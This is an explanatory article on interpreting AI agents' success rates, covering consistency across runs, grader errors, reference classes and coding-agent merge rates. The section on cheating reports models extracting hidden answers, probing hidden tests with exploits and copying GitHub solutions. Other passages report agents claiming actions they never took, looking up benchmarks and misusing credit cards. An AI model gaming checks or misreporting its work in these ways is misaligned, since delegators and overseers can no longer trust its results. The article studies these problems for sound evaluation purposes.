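# Success rates and run-to-run consistency of AI agents: using past outcomes to judge new tasks

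## What an agent's success rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools (such as a search engine, a code editor or a booking system), reading the results and choosing its next step until it finishes or reaches a limit. Its success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. People who delegate work to agents often use this rate as a forecast. If an agent got seven in ten earlier tasks right, they give it about a 70% chance of getting the next one right.

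Suppose a software team gave a coding agent one attempt at each of 200 tasks and logged 140 successes and 60 failures. The team is about to have the agent change the team's billing code, and must decide whether an engineer should read every changed line or skim the change and trust the tests. The agent's 70% success rate is a starting point, but how useful it is for judging the billing task depends on how the successes and failures were distributed across the 200 tasks, which a single percentage doesn't show.

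### Tasks, runs and configurations

Most of the terms here follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task is one piece of work with defined inputs and criteria for success. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies its prompts, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

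A success rate also depends on the agent's settings, so it applies only to a particular configuration of model, scaffold, settings and tools. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. For most of the models, they set the sampling temperature (the randomness in the model's choice of words) to 1.0 and the reasoning effort to medium, and they allowed the simulated customer at most ten follow-up messages. They warn that their results depend on conventions like these. Further training also creates a new configuration. When they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.8-27B, its average on the same tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

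Whether a run succeeds depends on the state it leaves the world in. An agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader (a test, another model or a person) examines the result and records success or failure. This record is the logged outcome, and a success rate counts only logged outcomes.

### Three quantities under one name

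"Success rate" can refer to three different numbers. One is the per-task success probability, the chance that a given configuration succeeds on one task in a single run. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 90% chance on one task and 50% on another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that this probability is fixed for a given task, configuration and grader, though it is usually unknown. The same task may be easier or harder for a different agent.

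An agent's average success rate over a set of tasks is the average of its per-task success probabilities, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. The observed share is the number of logged successes divided by the number of runs, 140/200 for the team, and it estimates the average success rate with some error.

Milletarì and Kundu have a small example that pulls the per-task probability and the average apart. An agent's workload contains two tasks. One makes up 75% of the requests, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.2. The other makes up 25%, and there the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. A request picked at random then succeeds with probability

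0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

A forecast of 35% is 15 points too high for the task that makes up three-quarters of the requests and 45 points too low for the other task. It is still right for planning the whole workload, because about 350 of every 1,000 requests will succeed. If the proportions of the two tasks were reversed, the average would be 65%, even though the agent was the same.

The observed share adds chance to this. If the team's 200 tasks are independent draws from the same stream of work as the billing task, the standard error of its 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the long-run average plausibly lies between 64% and 76%. Repeating old tasks narrows that range less than one might expect. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the observed average as

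τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN),

where ρ is the success probability on a task, τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task, and E denotes an average over tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the observed average was 48.25% with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too confident. Two hundred different tasks run once therefore tell the team more about its average on new work than ten tasks run twenty times each.

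The size of the error also depends on which average one wants to know. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, distinguishes the average on a fixed set of problems from the average in the wider population of problems they represent. If an agent always solves half of a fixed set and never solves the other half, every repeat of the test gives exactly 50%, with no sampling noise, but that result is little guide to how the agent would do on a new set. Ye cites work on repeated code evaluations in which the usual interval, computed by pooling all runs, was about twice as wide as needed for the same problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones, which are what a delegator nearly always has.

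### Two agents with the same average

Two imaginary agents each have an average success rate of 70%. Agent A always succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every task. In a log of 200 tasks, each run once, both would have about 140 successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues, as a central criticism of how researchers usually evaluate agents, that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

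The team should treat the two agents differently. Agent A is certain either to succeed or to fail at the billing change, and the 70% reflects only the team's ignorance about which. Any clue to the kind of task agent A fails at is very useful, because the team could give those tasks to its engineers and review the agent's other work only lightly. Retrying a failed task would only produce another failure. No such clue exists for agent B, so every result needs the same scrutiny, but a retry after a failure has a 70% chance of succeeding. Two metrics quantify this difference: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

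A few repeated runs would distinguish the two agents. Agent A repeats its first result every time, whereas two runs by agent B end the same way with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Many published scores do not allow this check. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the single-attempt rate, often from one run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

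Real agents lie between A and B, some much closer to A than others. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K3 had averages less than one percentage point apart, well within the margin of error.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in 1 to 19 runs | Tasks passed in no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
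| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra got the same result every time on three quarters of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3's results varied on four fifths of them. If GPT-6 Astra has passed a task once, there is good reason to expect it to pass again, and much less reason to expect this of Kimi-K3. The outer columns overstate certainty a little, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Counts like these also predict future runs only if the runs are independent of one another and the configuration stays the same. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on 25 banking tasks with eight runs each, states these conditions for its own repeated-success scores.

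### How success probabilities spread over tasks

The Beta distribution is a simple way to describe where a set of tasks lies between those two extremes. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of its curve over the range from 0 to 1. The height of the curve shows how common each success probability is among the tasks. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average success rate. For a given mean, the tasks cluster more closely around the average as α + β increases and spread out towards 0 and 1 as it decreases.

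Three beta distributions of success probability across tasks show how much agents with the same mean of 0.7 can differ. With α = 70 and β = 30, nearly every task has a success probability between 0.6 and 0.8, close to agent B. With α = 7 and β = 3, the distribution is a broad hump with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, it is U-shaped, with most tasks near certain success or certain failure, and the standard deviation is 32 points. Agent A is the limit as α + β shrinks to zero with the mean held at 0.7.

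The curve describes how the probability of success varies between tasks. Statisticians also use Beta curves to describe uncertainty about the probability on a single task, which is a different use. Fitting the curve to a set of tasks requires repeated runs of each task. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a curve for each model by counting successes in repeated short attempts at 57 mathematical reasoning problems and finding the α and β that make those counts most likely. The team's log has only one run per task, which is enough to estimate the mean at about 0.7 but not the sum α + β, so all three curves fit it equally well.

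Assuming that every task has the same chance of success can lead to bad predictions. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) examined groups of language models that judge answers by majority vote. If every judgment had the same chance of being right, the distribution of correct votes would have a single peak, and larger groups would make ever fewer errors. The actual distribution had two peaks, one at each end, and the error rate stayed level as the groups grew. Judging an answer is a much shorter job than an agent's task, but a delegator who applies an average success rate to every task makes the same statistical mistake.

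A Beta curve can fit poorly when a log mixes a few distinct kinds of work. In the two-task example, all the weight is at success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The Beta curve with the same mean and spread (α ≈ 0.83, β ≈ 1.54) peaks at zero and slopes down from there, with no second peak at 0.8 and plenty of weight between the two rates, where there are no tasks. Splitting such a log by kind of work is more informative than fitting one smooth curve to all of it.

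### Base rate, reference class and inherent risk

The base rate is the share of successes in a chosen set of past tasks, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting estimate for a new task. For the billing change, the team might use all 200 logged tasks and start from 70%, or use only earlier changes to billing code and start from their success rate.

The choice of which past tasks to count can change the estimate a lot. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.1% of all runs, but in 68.6% of runs on retail tasks and 8.3% of runs on car-insurance tasks. Someone who used the overall figure to judge whether it could handle an insurance claim would greatly overestimate its chance of success. However, narrower classes contain fewer tasks, so their rates are noisier, and it is hard to decide which past tasks are similar enough to count.

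In auditing, inherent risk is the chance that accounts contain a material error before anyone checks them. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts. For delegated work, inherent risk is the chance that the agent's result contains an error that matters before anyone reviews it. One minus the base rate gives a first estimate, which is 30% for the team. Rabanser and colleagues object that a plain success rate gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file, so this estimate is rough.

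Keeping inherent risk separate from review lets us ask how much review a task needs. An agent's inherent risk is the same whether or not anyone reviews its work, but a person who approves each result before it takes effect catches some of the errors. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to catch them. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

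### What a rate belongs to

A success rate depends on the agent configuration, the task mix, the grader and the period, and a change in any of them can change the rate. Fine-tuning changed Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by nine points on identical tasks, and in the two-task example a different mix changes the average by thirty points. The grader determines what counts as success. For 477 of their 507 tasks, Li and colleagues checked only the final state of the company's records, so a run that made the right refund and then misdescribed it to the customer could still count as a success. A stricter grader could have produced lower rates from the same runs. The period matters because models, scaffolds and the work change after the log is made.

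The team would therefore do better to report its figure as 140 successes in 200 coding tasks, with one run per task. The report should also name the model and scaffold versions, state that the repository's own tests were the grader, and give the dates of the first and last run. An engineer can compare each of these details with the billing change. If the team has switched models since the last entry, or if only four of the 200 tasks touched billing code, the engineer should give the 70% much less weight.

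## What counts as a success in the log

The software team counted a run as a success if the repository's own tests passed afterward, and 140 runs met that standard. The team could have used a looser label, such as the agent's own report that it had finished, or a stricter one, such as an engineer's approval or the absence of bugs in the following months. The choice affects both the success rate and the meaning of the forecast for the billing change. Here, the 70% forecast is the chance that the change will pass the tests, which it could do even if the billing code is wrong.

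### From "finished" to "no defect found"

The loosest label for success is the agent's own statement that it has done the work, but agents sometimes report actions they never took. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checks for this by comparing what agents tell customers with the tool calls the agents made.

An agent's confidence is also an inconsistent guide to whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how sure they were that they had succeeded. Some of the tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service requests. The group's results page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers 13 agents on 26 airline tasks. The agent with the lowest success rate, 32.1%, stated confidence levels that were off by 61 points on average. The agent with the highest rate, 83.1%, was off by only 7 points, but it was still poor at telling its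 successes from its failures. When one of its successes was paired with one of its failures, it had been more confident about the success 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Passing tests is stronger evidence because the tests check the result itself, but a reviewer may still reject work that passes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A coding agent succeeds on this benchmark if its proposed code change, or patch, passes hidden tests. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted about 68% of the human patches.

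METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. If the team's agent had the same gaps, its 70% on the tests would become 46% with the adjustment, or 35% without it.

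The gaps may not apply to the team's work. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest.

Approval is also a noisy label. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged, so whether a patch is approved may depend on who reviews it.

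A reviewer who looks only at the final result can also approve work the agent did improperly. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They then used GPT-5 to judge the full conversations, and disqualified a success if, for example, the agent had broken the company's policy, misstated it or invented details such as a price. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed this check. No model completed more than 24% of tasks properly in all four runs. The judge was a language model and may have made mistakes, although Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand.

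The strictest label counts a change as a success only if nobody traces a bug to it within a set period, such as 90 days. For billing code, this label is the closest to what the team cares about, because a rounding error may go unnoticed until customers receive their invoices. But the team has to wait 90 days to record a success, and rarely used code can go that long without a reported bug because almost nobody ran it.

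### Runs that pass by cheating

An agent can also pass a check by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

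The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks that were important to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The figure above 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

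Counting a cheating run as a success misleads a delegator if the next task offers no such shortcut. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because an agent that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351. Counting all 351 as successes would therefore have overstated its ability by 114 tasks, while counting them all as failures would have left out the 237 it could solve without copying. Where a rerun is practical, blocking the shortcut and running the agent again is better than either rule.

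Someone has to look for such runs, because the final grade does not reveal them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search agents' logs and found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others misused credit cards while booking flights. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary language-model judge with a method that combined fixed rules and a judge. The combined method used records of the agent's actions, logs from the services the agent used and the state the agent left behind. The ordinary judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the combined method detected.

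### Graders that fail good work

Graders also mark correct results as failures. Rabanser and colleagues credit *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) with finding errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys listed the wrong passenger details, and some required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. Other tasks were ambiguous or involved booking flights for past dates.

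Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved significantly for all agents when they removed the faulty tasks. On all 50 tasks, the 13 agents listed in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* scored between 21.3% and 58.8%, with a mean of 44%. On the 26 sound tasks, the listed scores range from 32.1% to 83.1%, with a mean of 62%. The 24 faulty tasks may also have been harder, so wrong grades may not explain the whole difference. The errors also distorted the confidence measurements, because an agent that solved a task and was sure of it appeared overconfident if the answer key was wrong.

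OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of them, flaws in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required specific implementation details. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a valid fix that used another name failed. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

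These percentages apply only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark if all the unaudited ones are sound. METR had maintainers review patches that failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR's sample was small and not random, but it did not concentrate on the problems that strong models fail. A grader with a low overall error rate can still cause many of a strong agent's remaining failures.

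OpenAI also found passes that are weak evidence of how a model will do on new work. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. The team's new billing change has no published solution that a model could have learned in training.

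OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later ran a similar audit on it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, according to Dan and colleagues. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of those 480, they classed 403 under defects that make correct solutions fail, and 56 under defects that make a task too easy or let incomplete work pass.

### Correcting the rate for grader errors

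The team can correct its success rate if it knows how often its tests make each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the chance that the grader passes a run that truly succeeded. Specificity is the chance that it fails a run that truly failed. The observed rate combines true successes that pass with true failures that slip through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

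*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

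Suppose a grader passes 80% of runs, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The true success rate, meaning the rate under the stricter label that the team used to check the grader, such as a careful engineer's verdict, is then 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 100 runs, about 73 are real successes that pass, and about 7 are failures that also pass. If specificity is only 50%, the true rate is 0.30/0.45, or about 67%.

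The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number smaller than one. The standard error of the team's 70% was 3.2 points. It becomes 5.0 points if the denominator is 0.65 and 7.2 points if it is 0.45. These figures don't include uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the grader passes good and bad runs at the same rate, so the denominator is zero and the observed rate contains no information about the true one.

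If the team knows neither figure, it can't work out the true success rate from the observed one. A grader that passes 80% of runs regardless of quality would show 80% for any agent. Rough limits on sensitivity and specificity help a little. If the team is confident that sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity is between 50% and 90%, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with true rates from 60% to about 88%. In that case the team should report the range, or call its figure a test pass rate and make no claim about true success.

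A better remedy is to have a trusted engineer regrade a sample. For a single log, the team can do this without calculating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the log shows a 70% pass rate, and the engineer finds sound work in 32 of 40 randomly chosen passes and 4 of 40 randomly chosen failures. The estimated true rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%. Checking only the passes would have missed the good work among the failures.

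The team should regrade a fresh sample when it changes agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several models can bias comparisons between them if the grader's error rates differ by model. This bias grows as the correction's denominator shrinks, so the correction can distort comparisons most when the grader is weakest.

### Tasks without an outcome

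Some tasks have no label yet when the team calculates its success rate. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, reviewers have accepted 60 and rejected 20, and the remaining 20 are still waiting for review. The final rate could be anything from 60%, if reviewers reject all the remaining tasks, to 80%, if they accept them all. Counting only the reviewed tasks gives 60/80, or 75%.

The 75% is a fair estimate only if the waiting tasks resemble the closed ones. Large or confusing changes may wait longest for review and be least likely to be approved. If reviewers reject 12 of the 20 waiting tasks, the final rate will be 68%. To reduce this problem, the team could count every task that started at least 30 days ago. Few of those should still be waiting, and the team could report the lowest and highest success rates possible once they are reviewed.

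The log also needs a rule for runs that crashed, ran out of time or were abandoned by the user. A crash is a failure for someone who needed the result, and leaving crashes out overstates the success rate of an agent that crashes on hard tasks. If an outage at the model provider stopped the run, the team may want to count it separately but should still keep the entry.

### Retries, human help and selection

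A log can overstate an agent's success rate by omitting failed attempts. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and an engineer restarts it after each failure, up to three attempts in all. If the engineer logs only the last attempt, the log will show success on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of tasks, but anyone who gives the agent a single attempt at a similar task should expect 50%. Retries that the scaffold makes automatically belong to the agent configuration, so they count as part of one run, provided that they will also happen on the new task.

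It can also be unclear whether to count a run as a success if an engineer helped, for example by answering a question, repairing a broken command or pointing the agent to the right file. Suppose this happened in 50 of the team's 140 successful runs and in none of the failures. The agent then succeeded without help on 90 of 200 tasks, or 45%. Some of the 50 might have succeeded anyway, so the unaided rate is between 45% and 70%. The 70% is the better starting point if an engineer will be available during the billing change, and the lower part of the range matters more if the agent will work overnight without help.

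People also tend to delegate the tasks they expect to go well. Suppose the team had 400 tasks, gave the agent the 200 that looked suitable and did the rest itself. If the agent would have succeeded on only 40% of the rest, its rate over all 400 would be 55%. The log doesn't include that lower rate, because the agent never attempted those tasks. The 70% is still a reasonable guide to new tasks that the team selects in the same way, but it is a poor guide to the billing change if the team has always kept such work for its engineers.

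Selection can also lower the success rate, for example if engineers give the agent only bugs they have already failed to fix. To find out how well the agent handles the tasks the team normally keeps for itself, the team could delegate a few of them, chosen at random, and review the results fully.

### What each log entry should contain

The team should give each run its own entry and store the labels from the agent, the tests and any reviewer separately. If the log has a single column for success, nobody can tell later which of them a "yes" came from. The team should also keep the agent's output, so that it can regrade old runs if it finds a faulty test. Dan and colleagues save each patch and grade it in a fresh copy of the environment. Under the original set-up, a script could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

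| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Task | A fixed identifier, the instructions and the kind of work |
| Configuration | Versions of the model and scaffold, settings and tools |
| Attempt | Number of this run on the task, and who or what started any retry |
| Dates | Start and end of the run, and the date of each label |
| Agent's report | Whether the agent said that it had finished |
| Tests | Result, and the version of the tests |
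| Review | Reviewer, decision and reason, or "waiting" |
| Later defects | Bugs traced to the work, and the date of the last check |
| Interruptions | Crash, time limit, outage or cancellation |
| Human help | What a person did during the run |
| Shortcuts | Any forbidden method, and whether anyone looked for one |
| Delegation | Why the team gave this task to the agent |
| Evidence | The agent's actions, the logs of the services it used and its final output |

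## Choosing which past tasks to count

The team can use the fields in the log to sort its 200 past tasks in many ways, and each way gives a different starting estimate for the billing change. Suppose the change adds a new discount rule, so it is both a feature and a piece of billing work. The agent succeeded on 70% of all the logged tasks, 66% of features in other parts of the code (66 of 100), and 37.5% of tasks that touched billing code (three of eight). Any task belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the team cannot determine from the records alone which class to use. This is called the reference class problem.

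### Rules for choosing a class

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Eight billing tasks are too few for that, so under this rule the team would use the 66% from the 100 other features. The rule doesn't set a minimum number of tasks.

The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the discount rule also changes the structure of the database, and the log has plenty of billing tasks and plenty of database tasks but none that were both. Neither class is narrower than the other, and their two success rates don't determine the rate for tasks that belong to both. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) proposes a formal way to reason about this case.

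In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects not only frequentism, which treats a probability as a share of outcomes in some class, but also versions of the other main accounts of probability. These include the subjectivist account, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. An engineer can believe to degree 0.6 that the billing change will succeed without choosing a class. But if she wants her belief to fit the agent's record, she has to decide which part of the record it should fit. Some accounts escape the problem, but Hájek contends that they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The billing change then has one chance of success given that it is a feature and another given that it is billing work, but no single chance independent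 of such conditions. He concedes that people still have to decide which of these conditional chances to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. If the team forecasts hundreds of tasks, it can check whether its forecasts for billing work, or for database work, were too high on average, and adjust them. The team can't use that check to tell which estimate was right for one particular discount rule.

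Many people make the opposite mistake and use no reference class at all. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and report that people rely mainly on the first kind even when they have little of it. A planner who thinks through the parts of a project tends to be too optimistic, because each possible setback is unlikely but the chance of at least one may be high. Likewise, if an agent's task needs ten steps to go right and each has an independent 97% chance of doing so, the whole task succeeds only 74% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky recommend an "external approach", now usually called the outside view, which starts from how similar projects usually turn out.

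They then adjust for what is special about the case. The forecast should lie between the class average and the value that matches one's impression of the case, and the less predictable the outcome, the closer it should stay to the average. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the choice of class with a publisher who wants to forecast a book's sales. Books of the same general type supply the most data but differ too much from one another. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be too few to show the range of possible sales. Books on the same topic could be the best compromise. They offered the procedure as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

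### Three merge rates for one agent

Public records of coding agents show how much the choice of class can matter. AIDev is a collection of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. Researchers mostly use the 33,596 requests made to popular repositories, meaning those with at least 100 GitHub stars.

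Three studies that used AIDev give different merge rates for Devin. One, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), counted all 4,827 of Devin's pull requests to popular repositories. Maintainers had merged 2,595 of them, or 53.8%. This rate counts requests that were still open as unmerged. Another, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), counted only closed requests that were in repositories with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Maintainers had merged 61.6% of the 2,252 Devin requests that met these criteria.

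Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied only Python repositories and collected closed requests until November 2025. In their data, 512 of Devin's 1,355 requests were merged, or 37.8%. The rest of the paper shows that these 512 requests were merged, although the table's caption describes their column as rejected requests. If the column held rejections, Codex would have a merge rate of 10%, but the paper's statistical model puts it at 73.5%.

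| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues: all requests | Pinna and colleagues: closed and reviewed | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: closed, Python | Same Python study, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% of 21,799 | 77.9% of 2,002 | 90.0% of 6,057 | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% of 1,541 | 74.5% of 569 | 53.8% of 541 | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% of 459 | 71.9% of 139 | 75.8% of 219 | 84.3% |
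| Devin | 53.8% of 4,827 | 61.6% of 2,252 | 37.8% of 1,355 | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% of 4,970 | 68.0% of 2,194 | 69.4% of 1,259 | 59.6% |

Leaving out open requests can only raise a merge rate, so something else must explain why Devin's figure is lowest in the Python study. The cause may be the programming language or the later months the study covers. The requests also came from only 50 repositories, so a few projects that closed most of Devin's requests without merging them could have lowered the rate.

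None of the three figures is right for every team. A team that has a person look at every request might start from 61.6%, and a team that works in Python might start from 37.8%. A Python team that reviews every request has a rate for each class but none for tasks that belong to both, which is the situation Thorn describes.

### Kinds of work

Merge rates vary widely by type of work. Pinna and colleagues studied 7,156 pull requests that a language model had labeled by type. Maintainers merged 84.0% of chores (routine maintenance), 82.1% of documentation changes, about 66% of both new features and bug fixes, 61.5% of test changes and 55.4% of performance improvements.

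These figures average over all five agents, so they don't apply to any one agent configuration. In the larger set that Ehsani and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 84% of Codex's chores, 57% of Devin's and 44% of Copilot's. Each agent's figure still covers whatever models the company ran under the product's name during those months. Devin's merge rate also changed over the period.

An agent that does better overall can do worse on a particular kind of work. Pinna and colleagues found that Codex had a higher merge rate than Devin overall (77.9% versus 61.6%) but a lower one on test tasks (59.6% versus 64.7%). Someone who wanted an agent to write tests might therefore choose Devin.

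The evidence for that choice is weak. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on particular kinds of work. With so many comparisons, a few will show large differences by luck, so they used a much stricter significance threshold than usual. Six comparisons met it, but the one on test tasks did not. The result also does not appear in the data from Ehsani and colleagues, where maintainers merged 84% of Codex's 2,029 test requests and 50% of Devin's 117. The filter for closed and reviewed requests had removed 91% of Codex's requests and 53% of Devin's, so it may have affected the comparison more than the agents' ability did.

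Codex's lead on bug fixes depends much less on the filter. It was 83.0% to 45.6% in the filtered data and 82% to 43% in the full data. A difference that appears with or without the filter is a better reason to define a class of tasks than one that depends on the filter.

Codex's overall merge rate is 29 points higher than Devin's, and the mix of broad task types each agent received explains almost none of that gap. Based on the figures from Ehsani and colleagues, if Codex had received Devin's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate on each type, its overall rate would have been about 83%, almost exactly its actual rate.

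### Repositories and reviewers

A likelier explanation is that the two agents worked for different projects. A repository confounds the comparison if it affects both which agent does the work and how often the work gets merged. Suppose one repository merges 90% of all requests, another merges 40%, and two agents are equally good. An agent that sends 80 of its 100 requests to the first repository will have a merge rate of 80%. If the other agent sends only 20 of its 100 there, its rate will be 50%, and the 30-point gap will be due entirely to the repositories.

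Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to remove this effect with a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline:

log-odds of merging = constant + agent effect + period effect + repository effect.

The odds are the chance of merging divided by the chance of not merging, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The repository effect is high for projects that merge nearly everything and low for strict ones. The model can then estimate how each agent would do in an average repository.

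In the raw Python figures, Codex leads Claude Code by 90.0% to 75.8%. After this adjustment, Claude Code leads by 84.3% to 73.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Codex's high raw rate seems to come partly from repositories that readily merge agents' pull requests. Devin is still last, at 43.0%, and its gap from Codex is still significant.

The adjustment is limited because few repositories used more than one agent. The study's repository counts for each agent add up to 549, but there are only 489 different repositories, so at most 60 used more than one. For the other 429 or more, the model can only compare agents across projects, which assumes that the remaining differences between projects average out.

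Whether a request is merged also depends on the people who decide on it. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged requests, of which 562 were still accessible. In 228 cases, nobody had meaningfully engaged with the request before it closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other requests. Only 133 had problems in the code itself, mostly failed tests or builds. The sample included similar numbers from each agent, so these counts don't measure how common each reason is in AIDev as a whole. They do show that many unmerged requests are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's code.

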